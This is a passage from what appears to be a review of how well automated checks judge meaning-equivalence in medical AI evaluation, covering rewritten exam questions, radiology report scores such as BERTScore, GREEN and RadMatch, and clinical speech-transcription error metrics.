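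The LLM judges probably assessed some of the 224 discarded rewrites when they were used to help set the entailment threshold, since the candidate values went as low as 0.70. But no clinician checked their verdicts on those rewrites. Reviewing all 224 would have added about an eighth to the clinician's first-round workload. Another option would be to mix in deliberately altered questions and count how many the filter accepts. This would directly estimate the false acceptance rate for those kinds of alteration, even if the rewriting model rarely makes them.

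### How a few altered questions distort the result

A few altered questions can matter a lot, because they are much more likely than faithful ones to change a good model's answer. Suppose 5 percent of 2,000 rewrites are altered, and a filter catches 90 percent of the altered ones and passes 90 percent of the faithful ones. Suppose also that the tested model changes its answer on 2 percent of the faithful rewrites that pass the filter, and correctly changes its answer on every altered one that passes.

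| | Altered | Faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| Rewrites that pass the filter | 10 | 1,710 | 1,720 |
| Changed answers | 10 | 34 | 44 |

Ten of the 44 changed answers, or about 23 percent, are correct responses that the test counts as instability. Yet 99.4 percent of the rewrites are faithful, so an expert audit would find very few errors. The filter is still well worth having, because without it 100 of 138 changed answers, or 72 percent, would be correct responses counted as instability.

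The problem is smaller for an unstable model. If the model changed its answer on 10 percent of faithful rewrites, it would make 171 real errors, and the ten correct responses would be less than 6 percent of the changed answers. A test that works reasonably well for today's weaker models may therefore become misleading as models improve, even if the filter stays just as good.

Contamination can also reverse the ranking of two models. A second model might change its answer on 2.3 percent of the faithful rewrites and on none of the ten altered ones. It would then change its answer about 39 times, against 44 for the first model, so it would rank as more stable even though it does worse on both kinds of question.

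One remedy that takes fairly little work is to have a clinician check the rewrites on which the model changed its answer. In the example, the clinician would read 44 pairs instead of 1,720, and the 44 include all ten altered questions. This would correct the first model's score but not the second's, because a model that gives the same answer to an altered question produces no change to check.

### How stable the medical models were

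The models in the May 2026 study were much less stable than the one in the example. Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They took each answer directly from the probabilities of the option letters, so none of the changes come from random sampling. On average, 7 to 17 percent of rewrites changed the answer, depending on the model and dataset. The clinician had removed the 15 rewrites judged to have altered the meaning, so altered questions are unlikely to explain most of these changes.

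A second measure, worst-case instability, is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one version and incorrectly in another. It ranged from 15 to 37 percent. This measure is more exposed to contamination because each question has almost nine rewrites on average, and the answer key stays the same, so one rewrite with a changed meaning is enough to make the question count as unstable.

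Low instability isn't always a good sign, either, because a model that gets every version of a question wrong counts as perfectly stable. On MedQA, the lowest worst-case figure was 15 percent, for a small model that answered only 29 percent of the original questions correctly, when guessing among five options would get 20 percent. The highest was 37 percent, for the most accurate model, which got 72 percent right.

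Medical training made no consistent difference to how often answers changed. Alkaeed and colleagues compared seven medical models with their general counterparts on both datasets. Only one of the 14 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and in that one the medical model did worse. At the usual 5 percent level, chance alone would produce about one such result in 14 comparisons.

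The kind of rewrite mattered more. Reframing the question caused the most changes. Rewrites in lay language, which may not be neutral, were also disruptive. Expanding abbreviations or switching between active and passive voice usually had less effect. This pattern could reflect a real weakness in the models, but looser rewrites also give GPT-4o-mini more chances to change the meaning.

Some of the instability came from compressing the models to save memory. On DiagnosisQA, the compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 7 percent of rewrites, compared with 3 percent for the full-precision version. At 3 percent, with the hypothetical filter above, about 16 percent of the observed changes would be correct responses to rewrites that changed the question's meaning. Contamination is therefore already a practical concern for the most stable model in the study, unless the final set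 is cleaner than in the example.

### Defining equivalence by the correct answer

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count an edit as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to reach it. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) instead requires the two wordings to be true under the same conditions.

The *Brittlebench* definition suits exams because it resolves the ambiguity that Morris described. If the correct answer hasn't changed, a model that switches away from it has made a mistake. The definition also allows edits that remove information, as long as the correct answer stays the same. For example, deleting a penicillin allergy from a question about diagnosing a broken wrist would be harmless, though the same deletion would matter if the model were writing a discharge note.

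To verify that the correct answers were unchanged, Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 edited questions, covering the four kinds of word-level edit most likely to cause trouble. It found five failures, which gives a preservation rate of about 99.8 percent. In one failure, the edit split the phrase "greater than" and obscured the question's logic.

Three people also labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 on 94 percent of it. GPT-5 rejected only 0.2 percent of pairs, so if the 94 percent refers to the same yes-or-no question, people must have rejected several percent of the pairs that GPT-5 accepted. The worst word-level edits lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and some of those losses might come from questions that no longer had a clear answer.

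As further evidence that the edits preserved meaning, Romanou and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.962 between original and edited questions, excluding paraphrases. This adds little, because a reversal of meaning can change a sentence vector as little as typos and extra spaces usually do. Frias's change from "withhold" to "administer", for example, scored 0.961. Scores from different embedding models aren't strictly comparable, but the example shows that a value around 0.96 doesn't guarantee equivalence. A few bad pairs among thousands would also barely change the average. The figure would be more informative beside the average for questions whose meaning was deliberately changed.

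The *Brittlebench* analysis makes clear where such pairs would end up. It scores each answer Y as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and splits the variance of the scores into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)],

where D is the question and P is the edit. The first part comes from some questions being harder than others. The second comes from the same question getting right and wrong answers in different versions, and Romanou and colleagues call its share of the total "brittleness". If a model answers nine of ten versions correctly, the variance within that question is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. It is the same whether the tenth version had a confusing typo or no longer had the same correct answer.

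Brittleness accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. A single kind of edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63 percent of cases. Many of the edits behind these figures, such as blank lines before and after a question, could hardly change a correct answer, so the general finding of fragility seems sound. The word-level results are less certain. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, science, mathematics and logic, so the preservation rate may not hold for clinical questions, where a typo in a drug name can turn it into the name of another drug.

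### Measuring preservation for each kind of edit

Studies often implement "typos" or "paraphrases" differently, which makes their results hard to compare. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) presents software from IBM Research that offers 68 standard edits, applied one at a time. To measure how well the edits preserve meaning, Tran had the language model Llama-3.3-70B judge whether the original and edited texts in each of 313 pairs meant the same thing.

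The judge accepted all the pairs with formatting changes and 74 percent of those with word-level edits. On average, it accepted 67 percent of pairs with edits meant to preserve meaning and 15 percent of pairs with edits that deliberately changed the content. It can therefore tell fairly obvious changes from harmless ones, but all the pairs came from six original texts, and Tran says the scores aren't a validated ranking of the edits. The exercise also exposed two bugs in the software.

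Tran's second measure is edit distance, which counts the characters changed. Tran left out embedding similarity because its scores tended to track the judge's, with a rank correlation of 0.57, and so provided little independent evidence. This is sensible, since a second check helps only if its result can differ from the first. Edit distance can show that a judge is merely approving nearly identical texts but, like an overlap score, can't show that the judge has approved an edit that reverses the meaning.

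Errors by the judge matter because the number of changed answers can be small. In an early result from 1,172 science questions, swapping easily confused words, such as "of" and "off", changed around fifty answers for each model. Average accuracy barely moved because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so counting individual changes is more informative than comparing averages. But if ten of those fifty changes came from questions whose meaning had been altered, a fifth of the changes could be correct responses to the new wording.

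One of Tran's examples is probably a false acceptance. An edit meant to reframe a task without changing its answer turned "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", and the judge marked the two as the same. "Paris" answers the first question but is very unlikely to answer the second.

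## Scores for AI-written radiology reports

Researchers also use equivalence checks to grade text written by medical models, such as radiology reports. A model drafts a report from a chest X-ray or other image, and a program scores the draft by comparing it with the reference, the report a radiologist wrote for the same image. Developers use the average score over many images to choose between models, and some also use the scores as rewards in training.

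In the exam-question tests, one text was a rewrite of the other. For radiology reports, the model and the radiologist write separately, so two accurate reports may share few phrases, and a dangerous draft may differ from the radiologist's report by a single word.

### What the radiology scores add

BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore treat a radiology report like any other text. The CheXbert score is the F1 over the 14 slots described earlier. The RadGraph score is the F1 over the observations, anatomical sites and links that RadGraph marks in each report, so it can also detect when one report places an opacity in the left lung and the other places it in the right.

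Neither score accounts for how much an error matters. GREEN is meant to do so by having a language model list and explain the draft's clinically significant errors in six categories: false findings, omitted findings, wrong locations, wrong severity, comparisons with an earlier scan that aren't in the reference report, and omitted comparisons that are in it. The categories come from ReXVal, a dataset in which six radiologists counted the errors in 200 candidate reports.

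### Four hundred altered reports

*ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether scores for AI-written radiology reports can separate serious errors from harmless differences. A language model rewrote chest X-ray reports, changing one aspect each time, such as location, severity, size or negation. Clinicians reviewed all 400 pairs. In half of them, the change is clinically significant, meaning it could lead to different decisions about diagnosis or treatment, as when a 3 cm mass becomes an 8 cm mass. In the other half, the change is harmless, as when the tip of a breathing tube is within 0.9 cm of the point where the windpipe divides instead of within 1 cm.

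| Score (out of 100) | Significant errors | Harmless differences |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| ROUGE-L | 87.9 | 66.0 |
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 |
| RadGraph | 81.4 | 58.6 |
| CheXbert | 87.7 | 90.4 |
| GREEN | 74.3 | 74.8 |

A good score would be much lower for the significant errors. BERTScore and six of the other eight scores in the study ranked the two groups in the wrong order. Only CheXbert and GREEN ranked them correctly, and their margins were well within their confidence intervals.

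CheXbert's scores differ widely by kind of error, which its average doesn't show. It gave 69.2 to significant negation errors and 83.8 to harmless changes in negated phrases, a useful gap. But it gave 99.9 to reports that put a finding in the wrong place, because it doesn't record location. GREEN did better on wrong locations, giving 66.6 to significant errors and 78.2 to harmless ones, but it barely separated significant negation errors (80.6) from harmless changes (82.5). Each figure is an average over only ten pairs.

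### The effect of unchanged text

Part of the design favours the reversed ranking. Li and colleagues kept most of the surrounding report in the significant pairs so that the error would be the main difference. In many harmless pairs they kept only the altered part, so that a score couldn't be high merely because the rest of the report matched. But this makes the two groups hard to compare because, as Morris pointed out, one changed word lowers a similarity score less in a longer text.

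A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), shows how strong this effect is. It turned each score into a yes-or-no verdict, using the threshold that gave the best result on whichever group the score handled worse. BERTScore classified only 24 percent of each group correctly and BLEU only 19 percent, when guessing would get about 50. Reversing BLEU's verdicts would get 81 percent right, so a rule that called an error serious whenever the wording was nearly identical would have beaten every purpose-built score in the study, although it makes no medical sense.

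Much of the reversal therefore probably comes from the trimming. Some may be natural, since Frias also found that people make fewer changes to reverse a statement than to restate it. A fairer test would make one significant and one harmless edit to the same full report. Lu and colleagues built 2,000 such pairs, but used them to train their own models rather than to retest the older scores.

The high BERTScore for reports with significant errors is a problem in itself, because a hospital that accepted drafts scoring above 95 would accept the average report with a significant error.

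### Tests on spine and CT reports

In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) avoided the imbalance by editing whole spine MRI reports and comparing each edited report with its original. They rescaled the scores so that an identical report gets 100 and a string of random words of the same length gets 0.

| Edit | Loss in BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase, such as "mild" to "slight" | 6.6% |
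| Reversed negation | 6.6% |
| Wrong spinal level | 5.3% |
| Swapped medical terms | 5.5% |
| Stock phrases or repeated text | 11.5% |

A harmless paraphrase and a reversed finding lowered the score by the same amount. BLEU did not help distinguish them, as it fell by 14.2 percent for the paraphrases alone.

Some of the other rows are less reliable. The swapped terms include both different findings ("disc herniation" and "disc bulge") and near-synonyms ("stenosis" and "narrowing"). The main text describes all these swaps as diagnostic errors, while the supplement says they preserve the meaning. One of the stock phrases, "No additional significant abnormalities are identified", is itself a clinical claim. The negation figure may also be too low. According to the supplement, the program removed or replaced existing negative words, so any report without one would have kept its score of 100 and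 reduced the average loss.

The rescaling helps because raw BERTScores are so close together. MAIRA-2, a model built for chest X-rays, began its report on one spine scan by describing clear lungs. Its average BERTScore on the free-text spine reports was 89.7, compared with 91.1 for ChatGPT-5.0. High scores were also a poor guide to diagnostic accuracy. When Palau and colleagues asked the models which discs were affected, the models' balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on affected and on unaffected discs) was between 50 and 57 percent, where 50 is chance.

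In *CTEST-METRIC*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) added increasing numbers of errors to chest CT reports. GREEN fell by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 after one error, 0.13 after two and 0.61 after several. RadGraph fell by 0.09, 0.16 and 0.40 respectively. BERTScore fell by only about 0.02 after several errors.

When Sharma and colleagues had a language model rephrase AI-written drafts without changing their content, the general text scores fell by 1 to 49 percent. Even the smallest of these falls was about half as large as the fall in BERTScore caused by several errors, so a small fall is hard to attribute to errors. GREEN and CRG changed least, but CRG compares only which abnormalities each report mentions, and it correlated negatively with expert ratings.

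GREEN also agreed best with the experts. Its rank correlation was 0.70, compared with 0.53 for RadGraph and 0.26 to 0.35 for the general text scores. The researchers picked 175 reports on which the scores disagreed most, so these correlations may not hold for ordinary drafts. Nobody independently checked the inserted errors or the rephrasings.

These results are compatible with GREEN's failure in ReEvalMed. GREEN seems reasonably good at detecting that a report has several errors, but poor at determining whether a single difference matters. A false alarm probably also lowers its score more for a short fragment than for a full report, which would have reduced its scores for the harmless pairs.

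### Language models that grade each difference

Newer scores are better at separating serious errors from harmless ones. CRIMSON uses a language model to match the abnormal findings in two reports and weigh the errors by clinical significance, given the patient's details. RadFact splits each report into single findings and tests whether the other report implies them, so it applies two-way entailment to findings rather than whole texts. FineRadScore corrects the draft line by line and rates the severity of each error it corrects.

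Lu and colleagues compared these with general language models on the ReEvalMed pairs. They told the models to list every difference and label it critical, significant or insignificant. A significant error was one that would "meaningfully alter, mislead, or distort clinical decision-making". A pair counted as significantly different if the model labelled at least one difference critical or significant.

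| Check | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 76% | 76% |
| GREEN | 46.5% | 58.5% |
| RadFact | 20% | 44% |
| CRIMSON | 25% | 19.5% |
| FineRadScore | 13.5% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.5% | 16% |

The first five rows somewhat overstate performance, because Lu and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same pairs they used for testing. The last two rows needed no threshold.

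The general models rarely missed a serious error, but most of them rejected too many harmless pairs. GPT-5.1 rejected more than half. This might be acceptable if a radiologist reads every flagged report, but it would make the model a poor judge of which draft-writing system is better. The published scoring rule may exaggerate the problem because it counts a harmless pair as correct only if the model lists at least one insignificant difference, so a model that lists no differences gets no credit.

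Splitting the work into two steps, first finding the differences and then grading each one, lowered GPT-5.1's false rejection rate from 57.5 to 30.5 percent but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 16 to 49 percent. A developer therefore can't assume that a prompt that works for one judge will work for another.

Lu and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma, on their 4,000 edited reports. Training reduced the share of serious errors it wrongly accepted from 51 to 24.5 percent, and the share of harmless differences it wrongly rejected from 91 to 20 percent. After training, both rates were about the same as CRIMSON's.

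On a second, much easier set of 50 pairs with short, simple reports, RadFact, FineRadScore and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no mistakes. This is good evidence that language models can do the task when the reports are simple and clinicians have removed the ambiguous cases.

### Matching reports finding by finding

*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) breaks the comparison down further. The program uses a language model to extract every finding, normal or abnormal, from both reports and match those about the same organ and abnormality. "Moderate pulmonary edema" and "no pulmonary edema" count as a match with conflicting status, so a reversal is one error rather than an omission plus a false finding. The program then uses fixed rules and the language model to grade differences in ten attributes, including side, location, certainty and size.

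Each finding also gets one of four levels of urgency: critical, urgent, notable or routine. An error takes the highest level among the findings involved. If the reference includes an urgent edema and the draft states that there is none, the error is urgent, even though the absence of edema would be routine by itself. The final score is the number of errors above the routine level. Unlike with a cosine or a percentage of matching findings, an error counts just as much when the rest of the report gets longer.

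An error's severity level also depends on why the doctor ordered the scan. In a CT scan for a suspected pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung's arteries), leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error. CRIMSON would miss this error because it compares only abnormal findings.

To test the program, Corbière and colleagues measured how closely its error counts followed those of radiologists. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two sets of counts put every pair of reports in the same order and 0 if they agree on the order as often as they disagree. The table covers ReXVal and MetricEval-BodyCT, a new set of 300 altered chest and abdomen CT reports.

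| Compared with a radiologist | ReXVal, all errors | CT, all errors | CT, significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| One prompt to the same model | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

RadMatch did much better than the older scores, but simply asking the same language model to count the significant errors worked about as well, and better for all errors on CT. The main benefit of RadMatch's extra steps is that a radiologist can trace each counted error to particular findings and contest it.

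The gap between GREEN's 0.16 on CT and the 0.70 that Sharma and colleagues found probably has more to do with the kind of report than with the statistic used, though τ usually gives lower values. Sharma and colleagues used drafts from seven fairly small models, which are likely to vary widely in quality. The reports in the newer set are rewritten copies of the reference with at most seven errors each, so a score has to detect subtler differences.

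Three radiologists also audited RadMatch on 60 studies. They confirmed 98.5 percent of its matches and agreed that 93.6 percent of the errors it counted were errors. Of the 100 errors it called significant, they considered only 75 significant. The radiologists saw RadMatch's decisions before giving their own, so these figures are probably higher than they would be in a blind comparison.

### Disagreement about which errors matter

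A better language model may not improve these results much. Six of the eight models that Corbière and colleagues tried in RadMatch had nearly the same agreement with radiologists on the chest X-ray sets, and the newest, GPT-6 Astra, was not clearly better. One likely reason is that the radiologists disagree about significance.

On the CT reports, two radiologists' counts of all errors had a τ of 0.69, but their counts of significant errors had a τ of only 0.40. In a separate set of chest X-ray reports, the figures were 0.89 and 0.77. RadMatch could reach 0.45 on significant errors in the CT reports, above the radiologists' 0.40, because a steadier score can agree with each of two readers more than they agree with each other if they are inconsistent in different ways. Matching the radiologists' level of agreement is therefore a fairly easy standard to meet here.

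Corbière and colleagues had a language model insert up to seven errors into each copy of the CT reports, intending every error to be clinically significant. Two radiologists who didn't know the intent then read each report. They logged 1,582 errors and rated only 29 percent as significant, meaning that the error would change the patient's management or follow-up.

The radiologists logged only three errors in 32 readings of reports without inserted errors, so they were not simply logging trivial differences that the model had introduced by accident. Most of the gap between the model's plan and the radiologists' ratings comes from invented findings, which made up 57 percent of the logged errors. The radiologists rated 71 percent of these findings as insignificant, often because the added finding was benign. If Corbière and colleagues had used the model's plan as the answer key, a check that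 agreed with the radiologists would have looked far too lenient.

Radiologists agree even less about particular kinds of error. Li and colleagues calculated how well the six ReXVal radiologists' error counts correlated within each of the six categories. The average correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.55 for significant errors and from −0.06 to 0.32 for insignificant ones. Some categories may have few errors, which would make the correlations unstable, but the results are a good reason not to treat one clinician's label as the correct answer.

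Some of ReEvalMed's labels are debatable. For example, it counts changing "A possible infiltrate is suggested" to "An infiltrate is likely present" as harmless. An infiltrate is a shadow in the lung that can indicate pneumonia. A doctor might watch and wait after reading the first sentence but prescribe antibiotics after reading the second. The label is defensible if the doctor would order the same follow-up either way, but that depends on the patient.

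In another pair, one version omits "on the right" from a description of blunting at the lower edge of the lung. Li and colleagues consider this tolerable because a clinician can find the side by looking at the images. Under RadMatch, the missing side would count as a major error unless both findings are routine. Li and colleagues' approach suits a radiologist with the scan open, but RadMatch's is better for a family doctor who receives only the text.

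A clinician who reviewed the training pairs made by Lu and colleagues objected to one edit being labelled "significant". The edit changed a report of no free air in the abdomen to one saying that free air could not be excluded because of poor image quality. The clinician considered the change insignificant because the patient would only need another scan. But free air can be a sign of a perforated bowel, so a surgeon waiting for the result might disagree.

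Such cases affect the error rates above. If GPT-5.1 flagged the change from "possible" to "likely", the benchmark would count that as a false rejection, though many doctors would want to know about it. Relabelling a few pairs would still leave BERTScore with a poor result, but it could change the ranking of checks that are only a few points apart.

### How the reference is written

An AI draft's score can depend on how the radiologist writes the reference report, even when the findings are undisputed. Suppose one radiologist writes only "Small left pleural effusion." and another, looking at the same image, writes "Small left pleural effusion. Heart size normal. No pneumothorax. No consolidation." An AI draft identical to the first report contains all four of its words, so its ROUGE score on single words is 1. Against the second report, the same draft scores 4/11, or 0.36. Its CheXbert score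 should fall too, because three slots are negative for the second report but blank for the draft.

The lower score is fair if the doctor ordered the X-ray to look for a pneumothorax, because the short draft leaves that question unanswered. Otherwise the difference is mostly a matter of house style. RadMatch therefore doesn't count it as an error when a report adds a normal statement or omits a routine one.

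Differences in writing style probably contribute to BERTScore's poor result on the CT reports. Corbière and colleagues had the language model rewrite all three copies of each report in the same style, chosen from about ten, such as terse or itemised. The copies of one report therefore differ only in content, but some styles are further than others from the original radiologist's wording. When the analysis pools all 300 copies, a faithful report in one of those styles can easily get a lower text score than an inaccurate report in a style closer to the original.

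Length can distort scores in either direction. In the spine test, BERTScore fell when Palau and colleagues added stock phrases or repeated the report. When another team used GREEN as a training reward, it favoured reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly because of repetition.

A reference can also leave out something visible in the image. One AI draft described a tube running from the oesophagus into the stomach, but the reference did not mention a tube. RadMatch counted it as a false finding, but the patient was on a ventilator, so the tube may well have been there.

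This limitation matters for a striking result from the program, in which Corbière and colleagues compared 13 CT report models with a fixed text that describes every patient as normal. In 38 of 41 comparisons across four datasets, the model made significantly more clinically important errors than the fixed text. Omissions in the radiologists' reports are unlikely to explain this. On two of the datasets, even in the most favourable case, a model would match the fixed text only if between 43 and 69 percent of its unsupported claims were not errors.

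## Speech-recognition errors in patient calls

Unlike a radiology report, a transcript has a single right answer, so word error rate suits it well and remains the standard measure. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) points out that a popular public leaderboard for speech recognisers reports only word error rate and speed. A clinician who never heard the patient cannot judge from these figures whether the transcript is safe to rely on.

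Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, compared word error rate and 27 other scores with clinicians' opinions of transcription errors. They give the example of "there is some extra bleeding" transcribed as "there isn't some extra bleeding". One of the five words is wrong, so the word error rate is 20 percent. Transcribing it as "there's some extra bleeding" would keep the meaning but give a rate of 40 percent, because one word is replaced and another dropped. In a thirty-word answer, the reversal would add only about 3 percentage points.

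### How two clinicians rated the errors

The study used 21 real calls in which Ufonia's automated agent questioned patients after cataract surgery, and 21 mock general-practice consultations from the public dataset PriMock57. Google's Chirp transcribed the calls and Deepgram's Nova-3 transcribed the consultations. Ellis and colleagues kept only what the patients said, left out perfect transcriptions and deliberately included some bad ones from the mock consultations. The 298 resulting pairs had an average word error rate of 51 percent, so they do not represent the recognisers' usual output.

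Two clinicians read each pair along with the preceding few turns of the conversation. They imagined having only the transcript and answered, "would it have changed your understanding of the patient's clinical condition?" They used 0 for no change, 1 for a change with minimal clinical impact, and 2 for a change with significant clinical impact. In the instructions, "it's not painful, just a bit gritty" becoming "it's painful" is a 2. Recording that an occasional smoker also vapes, when the patient denied vaping, is a 1. A wrong address is a 0, because the definition covers only the patient's condition.

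The clinicians gave the same label to 79 percent of the pairs. Cohen's kappa adjusts this figure for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa was 0.54, which implies a chance agreement of about 54 percent. It was this high because most of the errors were harmless. Most of the clinicians' disagreements were over whether to score an error 0 or 1, and they later met to agree on a final label for each pair.

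### How the scores compared with the clinicians

Ellis and colleagues then removed fillers such as "um" and calculated the scores on the 278 pairs that still differed. For each score, the table shows how much worse the average was for significant errors than for harmless ones, and the absolute value of the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) with the clinicians' labels.

| Score | Average gap | τ |
|---|---|---|
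| Word error rate | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Character error rate | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| BLEU (runs of up to four words) | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| BERTScore | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Sentence-BERT cosine | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Clinical BLEURT | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Two-way entailment (smallest model) | 0.51 | 0.42 |

The learned semantic scores, which use trained models to compare meaning, did best as a group. Two-way entailment had the strongest correlation with the clinicians' labels, but even that was fairly weak. BERTScore was barely better than word error rate. BLEURT, a model trained on human ratings of text quality, had a τ of 0.37 in its ordinary version, and medical training improved it little.

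A serious error can still get a good score. In one exchange, a doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient said "Not throat" but reported feeling something in the lips. The transcript replaced "Not throat" with "not so". The clinicians rated the error as significant because it removed the patient's denial of a closing throat, a sign of a life-threatening allergic reaction. Yet the word error rate was only 12 percent, BERTScore was 0.97 and one of the entailment models gave 0.996.

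Another patient, asked about nausea and vomiting, said "no, no, been feeling fine actually", and the transcript read "no no it's sitting fine actually". The clinicians considered this error harmless. The transcript had a word error rate of 33 percent and a BERTScore of 0.89. It scored worse on all 28 metrics than the transcript that lost the word "throat". Ellis and colleagues chose these two examples to show failures of the metrics, so the examples don't indicate how often such failures happen.

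The semantic scores were at a disadvantage because Ellis and colleagues calculated them from the patient's words alone, while the clinicians could also see the doctor's question. "Not so" is hard to interpret without that question, and an entailment model given it might have done better. A τ of 0.42 is also not as low as it looks, because so many pairs have the same label that even a perfect ordering would probably reach only about 0.7 on the usual version of the statistic.

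Semantic scores can also help show whether a transcript is understandable. *Assessing ASR Model Quality on Disordered Speech using BERTScore* (Tobin, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that, in recordings of people with speech impairments, BERTScore matched speech pathologists' assessments of errors better than word error rate did. It was more tolerant of contractions and similar changes that kept the meaning. But an error that changes the meaning, such as "not so", can also be understandable.

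### The cost-weighted judge

To replace these scores, Ellis and colleagues built an LLM judge from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reads both versions of the conversation, explains the differences and assigns a label from 0 to 2. They used a program called GEPA to improve the prompt instead of writing it by hand. GEPA tries a prompt on a few labelled examples and gives the model written feedback on its mistakes. The model then proposes new prompts, and GEPA keeps the ones that do well on separate validation examples. They used 218 pairs for training and 30 for validation, leaving 50 for the final test.

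GEPA scored the judge's answers with a cost matrix that rewards correct labels and punishes some mistakes more than others:

| Clinicians' final label | Judge says 0 | Judge says 1 | Judge says 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 1.2 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| 1 (minimal impact) | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 (significant impact) | −1.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Calling a significant error harmless gets the lowest value, −1.2, and calling a harmless error significant gets −1.0. Suppose an error is significant with probability p and otherwise harmless. The expected reward is 1.2 − 2.4p for a label of 0, 0.3 + 0.1p for a label of 1, and 2.5p − 1.0 for a label of 2. Label 0 has the highest expected reward until p reaches 0.36. A judge that followed the matrix exactly would therefore dismiss an error that had a one-in-three chance of being significant. A hospital that screens live calls would probably want a much larger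 penalty for missed errors.

The judge agreed with the final label on 90 percent of the 50 test pairs, with a kappa of 0.816. The 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at 82 to 96 percent for accuracy and 0.649 to 0.933 for kappa. The counts shown here, calculated from the published results for each label, appear with the labels the clinicians gave before their discussion.

| Rater | Significant errors labelled 2 (of 13) | Errors with any impact labelled 0 (of 19) | Harmless errors labelled 1 or 2 (of 31) |
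|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Clinician A | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Clinician B | 8 | 8 | 0 |

If a label of 0 means "equivalent", the judge wrongly accepted one of 19 non-equivalent cases and wrongly rejected two of 31 equivalent ones. This is far better than the older scores, but with so few cases, the judge's actual false acceptance rate could be as high as about a quarter. The judge and both clinicians were weakest on the middle label, with an F1 of 77 percent for the judge, 80 percent for Clinician A and 29 percent for Clinician B. However, the test contained only six errors with that label.

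Ellis and colleagues describe the judge's performance as comparable to a human's, and the judge agreed with Clinician A more than Clinician B did. But the two clinicians' joint labels also shaped the judge's prompt, so the test mostly measures how well the judge learned their particular standards.

The prompt that GEPA produced contains at least one questionable standard. It lists "once a day" becoming "twice a day" as a minor error, along with "two days" becoming "two weeks". Taking a drug twice a day instead of once may be tolerable for some eye drops after cataract surgery, but doubling the dose of a blood thinner could cause serious bleeding. The prompt does treat a change from 10 mg to 100 mg as critical.

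The results also depend on the model. With the same prompt, average kappa over five runs was 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.59 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.46 for GPT-5 and 0.14 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. GEPA had tuned the prompt to Gemini, so this is not a fair ranking of the models.

### Whose speech and whose judgment

Studying only patients' speech makes sense for Ufonia's calls, because the agent's words need no transcription. In an ordinary consultation, the clinician's words matter too, since they often include the diagnosis, drug names and instructions. Patients may still be harder to transcribe. In *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, Nolan and Burke (2026) had Google's NotebookLM transcribe 12 practice consultations between medical students and actors playing patients. It dropped or replaced 7.2 percent of the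 patients' words and 1.9 percent of the students'. But the students spoke about three times as much, so their speech had about as many errors that changed the meaning (9 per consultation) as the patients' (10).

Each dataset in the Ellis study also had only one recogniser, so any difference between the cataract calls and the general-practice consultations could come from the recogniser, the recordings or the medical topic. Both clinicians were ophthalmologists, although 175 of the 298 pairs came from general practice. Six of the ten authors worked for Ufonia, which would benefit from a cheap way to show that its calls are safe. The company's call data are private, but the labelled pairs from the mock consultations are public, so other researchers can check those.

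Removing fillers before scoring may have hidden important errors. "Uh-uh" can mean "no", and *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a 2026 review, cites an evaluation in which Google and Amazon systems got such sounds wrong over 90 percent of the time. The cleaning procedure replaces hyphens with spaces and then deletes every "uh". If a patient answered "uh-uh" to a question about chest pain and the recogniser missed it, the cleaning would also delete the answer from the reference transcript, and the two transcripts would appear to match perfectly.

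### Scores that give medical words more weight

Another approach keeps the older scores but makes medical words count for more. Shor, Bi and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical BERTScore*, calculate BERTScore twice, once over all the words and once over only the medical words and numbers, and combine the results:

Clinical BERTScore = k × BERTScore(medical) + (1 − k) × BERTScore(all).

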